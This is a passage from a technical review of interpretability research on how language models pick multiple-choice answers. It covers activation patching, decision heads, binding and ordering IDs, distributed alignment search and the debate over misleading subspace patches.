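Wiegreffe and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the failure of the earlier patches. The last token may not yet hold anything about the answer, or it may hold something that layer 24 overrides by reading the options again. The later patches succeed, so from layer 24 on, the state at the last token determines the answer even though the option tokens in the same run point to a different one. The later layers don't go back to the options and reverse the choice, at least on these questions, all of which the model answered correctly in both versions.

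Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the attention output and the MLP output separately and found that attention was responsible for the effect at layer 24. They then patched the heads one at a time on part of HellaSwag and traced the effect to a single head. Layer 24 is not at a comparable depth in Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, and Olmo, which has 32. But given the content gatherers, one would expect to find a single head that brings the answer to the last token.

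The logit lens alone would place the choice too late. In Olmo, the score of the chosen letter rises most at layers 26 and 29, at least two layers after the patch already controls the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to convert the information into scores for words.

The rise involves few parts of the model. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads add noticeably to the score of any answer letter. Attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 widens the gap between the chosen letter and the others, while the MLPs raise the scores of all four letters together. This widening seems to be separate from the ability to choose, judging by copies of the Olmo base model saved during training. The model's accuracy on colour copying rose from near chance to near 100 per cent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when the gaps between the letters were still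 small, and the gaps kept growing with further training.

### The switch to unusual letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues' most informative result comes from prompts that label the options Q, Z, R and X. At the last token, Olmo first gives noticeable probability to A, B, C or D, although none of them labels an option. At layer 29 it switches abruptly to the right letter from the prompt. Qwen makes the same switch at layer 23 of 28. The random letters O, E, B and P produce the same pattern.

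The patching results agreed with the lens results. Copying the last token's state from a prompt with unusual letters made Olmo switch decisively to the new letter only if the state came from layer 29 or later. In the earlier experiment, where the letters stayed the same and yellow moved, a state from layer 24 was enough.

Another patching experiment helps to explain the five-layer gap. It copied states from a prompt with options labelled A to D into the same prompt with options labelled 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. Layer 29 was again the key layer. In a footnote, Wiegreffe and colleagues offer one possible explanation. Layer 24 may bring in the chosen option's position, which is the same in both prompts, so copying that layer's state changes nothing. The label, which differs between the prompts, may then appear at layer 29.

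This would also explain the odd appearance of A to D, since a last token that holds "first" but not yet the label could favour A by default until a later layer retrieves the label Q. The prompts with numbers don't quite fit, because Olmo gave A to D almost no probability there. The idea that the model holds a list position and later turns it into a letter is close to the position pointer of Mueller and colleagues. It also agrees with the relabelling test of Wong and colleagues, which found the position before the letter.

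The first patching experiment shows where the answer arrives, but not whether the last token at layer 24 holds it as a position or a letter, because moving yellow from first to second place also changes its letter from A to B.

### Gathering the letters before choosing among them

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, first released in October 2025, describe what the model favours at the last token before the choice appears. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used the *tuned lens* instead of the logit lens. It trains a small linear conversion for each layer to match the model's final output closely, which partly corrects the mismatch in format that makes the logit lens unreliable at middle layers.

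On ordinary text, the earliest layers mostly predict very common words. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the first layer's top predictions, but about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues then gave the models MMLU questions and three other tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as labelling a film review positive or negative, with four worked examples before each question. The valid answers, which for MMLU are A, B, C and D, usually rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model. Later layers ranked them against each other, and Pythia's top choice kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers.

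They tested the two phases by copying the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into an MMLU question. When they copied it in early layers, Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D. When they copied it in later layers, Pythia answered "positive" or "negative", though the answer should have been a letter. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid answers above other tokens. GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B behaved similarly.

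The lens failed to predict the change in Llama3-8B, the newest of the four. "Neutral", which isn't a valid answer to the sentiment task, stayed among its top predictions, and on MMLU one of the four letters sometimes appeared in lower case. The patch does not depend on the lens, so the two phases may still exist in Llama3-8B even though the lens gets their timing wrong.

The paper's evidence for a late choice is less direct than it suggests when it describes a second phase in which the model "reasons" between options. The patch shows when the last token becomes tied to a set of possible answers. It doesn't test when the token comes to favour C over A, because the sentiment question supplies neither. The model also sees which answers are valid in the four worked examples, before it reaches the question. Smaller models tend to favour one option regardless of the question, GPT2-XL to an extreme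 degree, so some of the change in the later layers may not come from comparing options.

### A head that reads the ends of the options

The strongest recent evidence that models choose their answer at the last token comes from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The study uses questions that a model answers correctly unless a passage before the options argues for a wrong answer. It compares runs of Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B with and without the passage.

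Sun and colleagues patched one component at a time, copying its output from the run without the passage into the run with it. Most components made almost no difference, but in each model one or two heads restored much of the probability of the correct answer. In Llama-3 8B the main one was head 24 of layer 17. They call these *decision heads*. From the last token, these heads attend mainly to the newlines that close the options, the same option boundaries that Wong and colleagues probed.

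Sun and colleagues plotted the last token's state just before and just after this head acts. The states for different answers overlapped before the head acted and formed four clusters at the corners of a triangular pyramid afterwards. The plot covers only three directions, selected to show what the head writes. So although the model appears to choose its answer at layer 17, information about the answer could have been present in other directions before then.

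How the head uses the options is better established. Each newline already encodes which option it belongs to, and the head copies this code from whichever newline it attends to. When Sun and colleagues restored only the head's attention pattern, leaving the copied content unchanged, the probability of the correct option rose by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47, so nearly all of the effect comes from where the head attends. The options were always labeled A to D, so the code could represent either the letter or the position in the list.

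The same heads also matter when nobody is trying to persuade the model. Sun and colleagues used a benchmark in which extra context changes the answer from "cannot be determined" to a definite one, and selected 500 pairs of ambiguous and informative prompts for each model. Copying the output of Llama's head 24 of layer 17 from the informative prompt into the ambiguous one produced the definite answer in 44.6 per cent of pairs, more than any other head in the model. The best heads in Gemma and OLMo did so at least as often. In Qwen the best head did so in only 6 per cent of pairs, so a single head is only a small part of the mechanism there.

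Sun and colleagues compare their decision heads to Chinchilla's content gatherers, which also attend from the last token to the ends of the options. Together, the studies are good evidence that a few heads at the last token bring in the answer, in models of different sizes and from different developers.

### Where the answer arrives and where the model worked it out

These results show that information about the winning option reaches the last token through a few heads, but not that the model first identified the winner there. Two models could give the same answers in different ways. One could pick the winner at the end of the options by layer 12, with a head at layer 24 copying the result to the last token. The other could have no winner stored anywhere until a head at layer 24 compares the four options. In both models, patching the last token at each layer, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did,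 would have no effect before layer 24 and would change the answer from there on. The experiment can't distinguish the two models because it never changes any state at the earlier tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues describe this limit in their own work. Copying states from one question into another reveals a *cross-section* of the computation, a set of components that the information has to pass through, but can leave what comes before that set hidden. Wong and colleagues raise the same objection to both studies.

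Lieberum and colleagues also describe a way in which a head at the last token could select the right letter without any content gatherer. The state at a letter can record whether an earlier option was correct. A head could ignore every letter that comes after the correct option, and favour the remaining letters according to how many wrong options came before them. With white as the right answer, it would work like this:

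| Letter | Options read before it | Score that guides the head's attention |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 |
| B | brown (wrong) | 1 |
| C | brown and grey (both wrong) | 2 |
| D | brown, grey and white (white is right) | excluded |

The head attends to C, which has the highest score, and copies it. In this design the model has judged the options before the last token, and the head only finds the highest score. Lieberum and colleagues think head 45 of layer 30 may do something similar. Plots by Wong and colleagues show that in two newer models the letters carry a trace of whether the previous option was correct, so those models also have the ingredients for this design.

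This probably isn't how Chinchilla's main letter heads work. A rule of this kind needs keys that mark the correct letter by themselves, but the third term in the product of queries and keys, which measures this, didn't identify the correct letter. The correct-letter heads depend on the query, and the query depends on the content gatherers. Lieberum and colleagues leave open how the content gatherers attend to the right option. They speculate that the last token holds a compressed version of the question, which the head matches against the content of each option. If so, the model would first evaluate the options at the last token. But if the ends of the options already carry a mark of correctness, the model evaluated them earlier and the head only follows the mark.

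Evidence from Sun and colleagues favours the view that the model has already marked its answer at the options. They approximated the decision head's attention as the product of one factor from the last token and one from each option's tokens. The last token's factor is the same for all four options, so it affects how sharply the head focuses but not which option ranks first. The ranking depends on a single number at each option. When they changed that number at one option's newline, the head's attention shifted and the model's answer changed with it.

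They then looked for the source of the number. They copied attention outputs at the option tokens, several layers below the decision heads, between prompts with and without the persuasive keywords, and this changed both the number and the answer. When they repeated the copying with the decision heads' attention held fixed, the effect on the answer shrank, so much of the influence of those earlier layers comes from changing where the decision heads attend. The model had therefore scored the options at their own tokens before the head at the last token compared them.

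This evidence suggests that the model scores each option at that option's position, as would be expected from the per-option probes of Wong and colleagues, and then picks the highest score at the last token. Such a model wouldn't need to store a winner at the end of the options. It could also handle questions such as the one about copper and silver, provided the scores are graded.

The tracing experiments cover only the part of the score that persuasive keywords change. For ordinary questions, Sun and colleagues show that the same heads matter, but they don't show at which layer or token the model writes the score that guides those heads.

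## The view that the model stores a place in the list and looks up the letter

On this view, the model stores the place of its chosen answer in the list, and later layers look up the letter at that place.

The pointer could reconcile the other two views, since it would explain both the relabelling test and Olmo's late switch to unusual letters. But it leaves open when the model chooses, because the model could set the pointer at the end of the options or at the last token.

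The idea comes from research on how a model keeps track of which things in a prompt belong together.

### Binding IDs

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asks for Bob's city. To answer Bangkok, the model must link Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, a *binding ID*. "Alice" and "France" share one ID, and "Bob" and "Thailand" share another. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the same ID.

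In their account, a tag is a vector that the model adds to the state of the word:

state at the name = f(name) + b(k)

state at the country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To test this, they estimated the difference between tag 0 and tag 1 from 500 samples and used it to swap the tags of "France" and "Thailand" inside LLaMA-30b. If the model uses the tags to link names to countries, it should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the tags on the two names had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, because each name's tag again matched its own country's. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

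A tag differs from a token's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position signal that the model attaches to each token, so that the states of the two names seemed to trade places, the answers barely changed. The tags also worked across tasks. In a version with three pairs, tags from a prompt that lists all the names before all the countries gave 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags and 31 per cent for random vectors.

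Feng and Steinhardt found that one task, a multiple-choice one, doesn't work this way. The model reads two labelled options, "Negative" and "Positive", and then a film review to classify. Because the options come before the review, the model has to link each letter to its option without knowing which one it will need. They used the instruction-tuned Tulu-13B because LLaMA-30b couldn't handle the format. They took two prompts that differ only in which letter labels which option, and copied the model's states at the end of each option line from one prompt to the other. Both prompts have the same text there, so under the binding-ID account the copied states should be interchangeable, but copying them almost completely reversed the model's answers.

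They concluded that the state at the end of an option holds the option and its letter together, which they call *direct binding*. Such a model could search for the option by its meaning and read off the letter, without representing the option's position in the list, such as "second". But the evidence comes from one model and a two-option task in an unusual order. It also concerns how the model stores the letters, so the model could still use a position to find the right option and then read the letter at its end.

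### The ordering ID

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* suggests that a binding ID is closer to a number on a line than to an arbitrary label. For example, a prompt might put the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M, then ask what Box Z contains. Dai and colleagues examined the state at the letter Z in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, states like this one lined up along a single direction in the order the prompt had mentioned the boxes. They call a box's place in this order the *ordering ID*. It counts items, not tokens, so adding filler words at the start of the prompt doesn't change it.

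They then moved the state at Z along that direction:

x* = x + α Bᵀ(B x + β v)

Here x is the original state, B holds the directions that PCA found, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps and α scales the whole change. The prompts list seven boxes. One step made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and further steps moved the answer further down the list, though not always one item at a time. In one example, two and three steps both gave the third item and four steps gave the fifth. Dai and colleagues attribute this to each place in the order covering a stretch of the line, so that a step can fall short of the next stretch or jump over one.

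In multiple choice, this would mean the model stores "third" as a point on such a line. Moving the point one step along would make the model answer with the fourth option's letter, whatever that letter is.

Later work suggests that models don't rely on order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Position reliably identified items near the beginning or end of the context but was less precise for items in the middle. The models combined it with a *lexical* mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a *reflexive* one, which points directly at the item itself. In a multiple-choice question, the lexical mechanism would carry "white" to the last token and look for the letter beside that word. With only four options, the imprecision of position may matter little. If it does matter, a positional pointer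 should fail more often on the second and third options than on the first and last.

A single number is also not enough for more complicated texts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) used passages in which several entities each have several attributes. The models' states encoded which entity and which relation a word belonged to, like row and column numbers in a table, and a linear method could read both numbers almost perfectly from a few directions in those states. A list of options needs only the row, since each option has one letter.

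Transformers can learn to look things up. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small one from scratch on 17-line programs in which a variable may be set to a number or to another variable. It learned to follow chains of up to four assignments and reached over 99.9 per cent accuracy. When they changed the number at the start of a chain, they could often trace the new number from line to line towards the question. That model passes the value through the network, whereas a model with a position pointer would carry an address and fetch the value at the end.

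### A test that separates position from letter

Mueller and colleagues turned the pointer idea into a hypothesis that an experiment can reject. They wrote it as a small causal model with two variables. The prompt determines the winning option's position, a number from 1 to 4, and the position determines the letter. Under this hypothesis, the language model stores the position somewhere inside it and uses it to find the letter. The causal model doesn't describe how the language model computes the position.

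The test is activation patching applied to part of a state. These two prompts are made up, but they follow the benchmark's design:

```
Question: This object is white. What color is this object?
A. brown
B. grey
C. white
D. black
Answer:
```

```
Question: This object is white. What color is this object?
H. black
E. white
M. brown
R. grey
Answer:
```

White is third with the letter C in the upper prompt, and second with the letter E in the lower one. When the researcher patches part of the lower prompt's state into the upper prompt, the output depends on what that part contains:

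| What the copied part holds | Predicted output on the upper prompt |
|---|---|
| The winner's position, second | B, the letter that stands second in the upper prompt |
| The winner's letter, E | E, although no option in the upper prompt has that letter |
| The winner's wording, "white" | C, as before |
| Nothing that affects the answer | C, as before |

The output B is the informative one because it isn't the right answer to either prompt. A model would be unlikely to write it unless it had picked up the position "second" and then looked up the letter in its own list.

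Changing only one thing between the prompts is less informative. If white moves to second place and the letters stay the same, the position and the letter both predict B. If only the letters change, the position predicts no change. Mueller and colleagues use all three kinds of pair and average the results.

### Distributed alignment search

Copying a whole state would transfer the position and the letter together, if the state holds both. Mueller and colleagues therefore use *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method that learns which part of the state to copy. It replaces the state h₁ in the upper prompt with

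h = h₁ + U Uᵀ (h₂ − h₁)

where h₂ is the state from the lower prompt. The columns of U are k directions at right angles to each other. The formula replaces the state's values along these directions with those from h₂ and leaves everything else as it was. The method finds U by trial and adjustment:

1. Start with random directions.
2. Make the replacement on many pairs of prompts and record the model's output.
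3. Adjust U so that the output predicted by the causal model, B in the example, becomes more likely.
4. Repeat, and then measure the result on questions that played no part in the training.

The language model stays fixed throughout. A linear probe's directions only need to predict the winner's position, whereas DAS looks for directions where swapping the values changes the answer in the predicted way.

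Mueller and colleagues allowed 16 directions for the position and half of the residual stream's dimensions for the letter, because representing a token's identity takes more dimensions than representing a number from 1 to 4. In Llama-3.1 8B, half is 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions.

The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of pairs in which the model's output matches the causal model's prediction.

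On this measure, a patch that has no effect still scores about 33 per cent for position if the three kinds of pair count equally. The model keeps writing its original letter, which is wrong when the winner has moved but right when only the letters differ. A patch that transfers only the letter also scores about 33 per cent, because it gives the right output only when the winner moves and the letters stay the same. Position scores are therefore best compared with a baseline of about a third.

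### The benchmark's scores

Each cell gives the mean over all layers, with the figure for the best layer in brackets. For comparison, the third column gives the results of copying the whole state without learning any directions.

| Task and model | Position, with DAS | Position, whole state | Letter, with DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 43 (74) | 88 (94) |
| ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 47 (72) | 88 (99) |
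| Colour copying, Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 44 (77) | 95 (97) |
| Colour copying, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 46 (68) | 94 (100) |
| Colour copying, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 49 (99) | 86 (95) |

The ARC-Easy rows are the most dependable because each of the benchmark's two test sets has 1,188 questions. At the best layer, the model's answer after DAS patching matched the position hypothesis's prediction in 88 per cent of pairs for Gemma and 84 per cent for Llama. These averages include pairs where the hypothesis predicts no change, which are easy to get right. Even if all of those were right, the success rate on the other two kinds of pair would be 82 per cent for Gemma and 76 per cent for Llama, still far above what a patch with no effect could achieve.

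The colour scores are higher at the best layer but are based on much less data. The test sets have 50 questions each, and Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the model gets either prompt wrong. Qwen correctly answered only 52 per cent of the colour prompts that used random letters, so its perfect score may come from a few dozen pairs.

Nevertheless, the middle column shows that copying Qwen's entire state at its best layer, without any learned directions, produced the answer predicted by the position hypothesis 99 per cent of the time. At that layer, the state evidently carries the winner's position and little else that affects the answer. If it had also carried the letter, the model would have written the other prompt's letter. In the two larger models, copying the entire state matched the prediction only 68 to 77 per cent of the time, so their states probably mix position with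 other information at every layer that Mueller and colleagues tried.

### Where the pointer appears

Mueller and colleagues patched two tokens, the last token and the letter that labels the correct option ("C" in the upper prompt). For Gemma, they report that DAS finds the correct option's position at that letter in the middle layers and at the last token in later layers. They interpret this as support for their causal model, in which the language model identifies the position before it fetches the letter.

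However, the signal at the correct letter can't be the model's choice, because "C" comes before "white". The state at "C" can hold its own place in the list, and the last token could copy that place when it gathers information about the winning option. That would explain why changing the place stored at "C" changes the answer. The researcher has to know the right answer in advance to choose which letter to patch, while the model has to find it in some other way. In these experiments, the pointer therefore records the model's choice only at the last token.

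The letter's high averages need similar care, because the mean of 88 per cent on ARC-Easy doesn't show that the model had selected a letter early on. Copying the whole state necessarily works at the last layer of the last token, because the model is about to write the letter there. DAS could isolate the letter at almost every layer, but Mueller and colleagues use the score from the better of the two tokens at each layer. In early layers, the state at "C" is still close to the token itself. Replacing the part that identifies it as C with E is much like retyping the label, and a competent model will then answer E.

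### Later scores on the same test

Two later papers report other ways of finding the pointer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark. Only one team entered the part about causal variables, with two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. On colour copying, the stronger method raised the position score from 77 (91) to 81 (94) in Llama and from 78 (100) to 81 (100) in Qwen. These are small gains on a small test set, and nobody submitted results for ARC-Easy.

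Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use. The gains may therefore come more from the method's power than from the pointer's precision.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) started instead from a description of the model's states unrelated to multiple choice. They group states into regions, each with a centre and a few directions along which its members vary. A trained mask then selects the centres and directions that best carry the winner's position. On colour copying, this method scored 80.2 per cent in Gemma and 70.5 in Llama, against about 92 for DAS in both models. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting states into many separate features, reached about 65.

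The most telling result came from Gemma, where the position score fell from 80 to 39 per cent, close to the floor of a third, when Shafran and colleagues let the mask choose only the centres of the regions. The same restriction hardly affected the scores for facts about a city, such as its continent. So a position such as "third" is a small variation within a region, whereas a topic might have a region of its own. This fits the ordering ID of Dai and colleagues, which is a step along a line.

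### What a learned subspace can find

A known weakness of DAS is that its directions may change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a state has just two numbers. The first follows the winner's position, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but changing it would change the answer. If the state is (0, 0) in the upper prompt and (2, 0) in the lower prompt, copying either number by itself has no effect, because no later layer uses the first and the second is the same in both prompts.

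DAS can instead select a diagonal direction, u = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and its part along u is (1, 1), so the patched state is (1, 1). The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the answer changes. Under the test, this would count as evidence that the model uses a position, although the model never does so in normal operation.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. DAS doesn't always find what the researcher is looking for. When Mueller and colleagues also tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, the best layer scored 35 per cent in Gemma and 65 in Llama. The whole-state result is more direct because it involves no learned directions that could create a new route. Qwen's 99 per cent on that test is therefore better evidence for a pointer than its perfect score with DAS, though the sample is small. For the larger models,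 the case for a clean position variable depends more on DAS.

The benchmark also leaves out the questions that a model gets wrong. In every pair it includes, the correct option is also the one the model chose, so the pointer could record either the correct answer or the model's choice.

The main gap in the evidence on when the model chooses is that Mueller and colleagues didn't patch the end of the options, where the relabelling test found a readable position. Their results support a pointer at the last token that the model uses to find its letter. The model may have copied that pointer from the end of the options, or built it at the last token from information at the individual options. Copying the position at the end of the options from one prompt to another, and checking whether the model then writes B, would help distinguish these possibilities.

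## Does changing the early signal change the answer?

Wong and colleagues patched both of the early signals that their probes had found. Patching the signal at the option boundaries, which marks an option as correct or incorrect, shifted the answer a lot in Llama and roughly half as much in Qwen. Patching the signal for the winner at the end of the options hardly shifted the answer. That signal had a large effect only at the last token, where every account predicts a large effect. So the models seem to use their early judgements of individual options, but there is little evidence that they use an early record of which option won. This null result is weaker than it looks, though, because the patch could not have changed anything on half of the prompts.

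### Patching only what a probe reads

For the per-option probe, which has one weight vector w, the part of a state that probe-aligned patching copies is a single number:

s = w · r

Here r is the state at an option boundary. Wong and colleagues compute s in both runs and add the difference to the corrupted state along w:

r(patched) = r(corrupted) + (s(clean) − s(corrupted)) w

If s is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, the patch moves the state 5 units along w and leaves the component perpendicular to w unchanged. If w has length 1, the probe's output is then exactly 3, and no smaller change to the state would produce that output.

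The four-way probe for the winner has four weight vectors, which form the rows of a matrix W. The patch replaces everything in the state that any of these rows can read, known as the row space of W:

r(patched) = r(corrupted) + P (r(clean) − r(corrupted))

Here P = U Uᵀ, as in distributed alignment search, but the directions in U span the probe's row space and are not chosen for their effect on the answer.

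W has four rows, but its row space should have only three dimensions. Adding the same vector to all four rows changes every class score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the penalty on large weights favours rows that sum to zero. Each row is then the negative sum of the other three.

### Two corrupted prompts and two ways of matching options

Wong and colleagues used two kinds of corrupted prompt. Each exchanges something between the winner and one other option, either their letters or their contents. For the colour question with a white object, the clean list is:

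```
(A) brown↵
(B) grey↵
(C) white↵
(D) black↵
```

With the letter moved, it becomes:

```
(C) brown↵
(B) grey↵
(A) white↵
(D) black↵
```

With the content moved, it becomes:

```
(A) white↵
(B) grey↵
(C) brown↵
(D) black↵
```

The right answer to both corrupted prompts is A. A patch works if it brings back C.

The clean state after "white" could go in two places in a corrupted prompt. Matching by content puts it after "white" again, while matching by letter puts it after option C, which is now brown. Wong and colleagues also patched the option that had traded places with the winner, using the same rule, so each patch covers two boundaries.

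The table gives their faithfulness scores for the per-option signal. For comparison, the last column shows the results of copying the entire state at the same boundaries.

| Model | Corrupted prompt | Options matched by | Probe's direction only | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | letter moved | content | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | letter moved | letter | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | content moved | content | −0.281 | 0.702 |
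| Llama-3.2-3B | content moved | letter | 0.747 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | letter moved | content | 0.047 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B | letter moved | letter | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-8B | content moved | content | −0.003 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | content moved | letter | 0.380 | 0.910 |

Patching the probe's direction worked when the options were matched by letter and did almost nothing when they were matched by content. Wong and colleagues infer that the state at an option boundary mixes detailed information about the content with a small component tied to the letter. Later attention might use that component to link the winning option to the letter the model writes.

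### What a plain correctness mark would do

Given the prompts, a simpler explanation could be that the probe's direction only marks "correct" or "incorrect" and has no link to the letter.

For the prompt with the letter moved, matching by content copies the mark after "white" in the clean run to the position after "white" in the corrupted run. White is correct in both runs, so the patch replaces one "correct" mark with another. Brown is incorrect in both, so its "incorrect" mark is also replaced with another like it. The patch therefore changes nothing, and the model still answers A.

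Matching by letter copies white's "correct" mark to brown, because brown now has the letter C, and copies brown's "incorrect" mark to white. If the model uses these marks, it will treat brown as the right answer and write brown's letter, C. Faithfulness goes up even though the patch transferred no information about letters.

The prompt with the content moved works the same way. The table sets these predictions beside those for a direction that holds the option's letter:

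| Corrupted prompt | Options matched by | What happens to the marks | Score if the direction holds a mark | Score if it holds the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter moved | content | white stays correct | 0 | up to 1 |
| letter moved | letter | brown becomes correct | up to 1 | 0 |
| content moved | content | white stays correct | 0 | up to 1 |
| content moved | letter | brown becomes correct | up to 1 | 0 |

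The two hypotheses make opposite predictions in every row, and the scores match the predictions of the correctness-mark hypothesis. If this direction held the letter, the patch would work when options are matched by content, because only then does it put a C where there was an A. Matching by letter would replace one C with another. The scores are better when options are matched by letter, which is evidence against a link between this direction and the letter. They also show that both models use a correctness mark at the option boundaries, which satisfies the second of the three tests of commitment, applied to single options.

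One score doesn't fit a pure mark. When the content moves and the options are matched by content, a pure mark would give zero, but Llama scores −0.281. In that row, the patch moves a state from the third line to the first. In the other content-matched row, white stays on the third line and the score is −0.01. The strength of the mark may therefore depend on the line. If a correct option gets a stronger mark on the third line than on the first, copying its state to the first line would make the model favor A more and push C's logit below its corrupted level. Qwen shows no such effect.

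Qwen's scores of 0.450 and 0.380 are also modest. If A's logit falls as much as C's rises, the two are about equal at a score of 0.5, so A's logit would on average still be slightly higher in Qwen. Wong and colleagues mention that a single direction may be too narrow if a model spreads its evaluation of an option over several directions.

### Whether a patch along one direction can mislead

These scores come from a kind of patching whose reliability is disputed, because a patch along a chosen direction can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The diagonal-direction example for distributed alignment search shows this problem.

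The best-known demonstration of the problem is in Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In their task, GPT-2 Small reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave something to someone, and has to supply "Mary". The model relies on a signal for the order of the two names, and they searched for a direction that carries it. They scored each patch by the share of the logit gap between the names that it removes, so 100 per cent means the two names have equal logits.

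Earlier work had found that the MLP of layer 8 contributes very little to the task. Copying its whole activation gave −8 per cent, a small change the wrong way, while copying only a learned direction gave 46.7 per cent. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of this direction that the MLP's output weights cancel, and the score fell to 13.5 per cent. The learned direction had combined a component that differs between the prompts but has no effect with one that has an effect but normally stays the same.

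The results were much better in the residual stream, where the learned direction scored 140.7 per cent, the whole state 123.6 per cent, and the learned direction without its ignored part 127.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as faithful to what the model does and argue that patches in the residual stream are less likely to mislead. Wong and colleagues also patched the residual stream.

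Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that these cases are illusions. The states that real inputs produce usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include an ignored part. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the questions right. They read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in the logits because several components may each contribute part of the effect, and three components that each close half the gap would together change the answer. The same disagreement applies to Qwen's 0.450, which is a real shift but may not change the answer.

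Wu and colleagues also give a counterexample. In a toy network, an input x produces the state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) is sound. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the full direction gives an output of 5, but this part alone gives only 1.8. A test that compares the two would therefore reject a sound direction.

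The counterexample depends on leaving the non-ignored part at its original length of about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line this part spans, which amounts to stretching it to length 1. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The misleading direction in the same network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also has a non-ignored part along this line, so it passes the test too, and we can't tell from this tiny network whether the test works. Still, a patch can't be dismissed just because later layers ignore a large part of its direction.

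In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make the dispute measurable. They split a state into parts at right angles to each other and prove that, to first order (for changes small enough that the output responds in proportion), the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining parts together push the output the other way. A larger effect does not mean that the part isolates the variable more cleanly.

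Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess over the whole-state effect to how a direction is learned. Across fourteen models, directions trained to make the patched output as certain as possible usually had larger effects than the whole state, while directions trained to match the size of the model's own effect did not. Fitting a direction only to the states does not optimize for a larger effect. After they corrected an error in the released code for CausalGym, a benchmark for direction-finding methods, probes and differences between averages came close to the whole-state effect on 19 tasks. The trained directions still exceeded it on all 19.

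Wong and colleagues' probes are in the safer group because they were fitted without using the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing each one-direction score with the whole-state score at the same place. When the options are matched by letter, the one-direction score is 93 per cent of the whole-state score for Llama with the letter moved, and 63 and 42 per cent for Qwen. One would expect these proportions if the direction carries part of what the model uses. The exception is Llama with the content moved, where one direction scores about four times as much as the whole state (0.747 against 0.178).

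### What the rest of the state carries

If the effects of the one direction and the rest of the state add up, subtracting the one-direction score from the whole-state score roughly estimates what the rest contributes. The estimate is rough because these patches are large, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's result holds exactly only for small ones. They also tested only models without instruction tuning. The middle column shows how the patch affects the letter information at the boundary where the clean winner's state arrives.

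| Corrupted prompt | Options matched by | Letter information | Rest of the state, Llama | Rest of the state, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter moved | content | C replaces A | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| letter moved | letter | C replaces C | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| content moved | content | C replaces A | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| content moved | letter | C replaces C | −0.57 | 0.53 |

For Llama, the rest of the state restores the whole gap whenever the patch brings in a new letter. It contributes almost nothing when the letter is moved and the options are matched by letter, where the patch leaves the letter information unchanged. The boundary state therefore seems to contain both a correctness mark and the option's letter, in different directions, and the model uses both. The two are less clearly separated in Qwen, where the 0.27 and 0.53 probably include information about correctness that the single direction misses.

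The clearest case is Llama's score of 1.02. In that experiment, both prompts word the options the same way and have the correct answer, "white", on the third line, so only the letters differ. Copying the boundary states made C as strong as in the clean run, although the token in front of "white" was still A. The state at the end of the option must therefore contain the letter, and later layers must read it from there.

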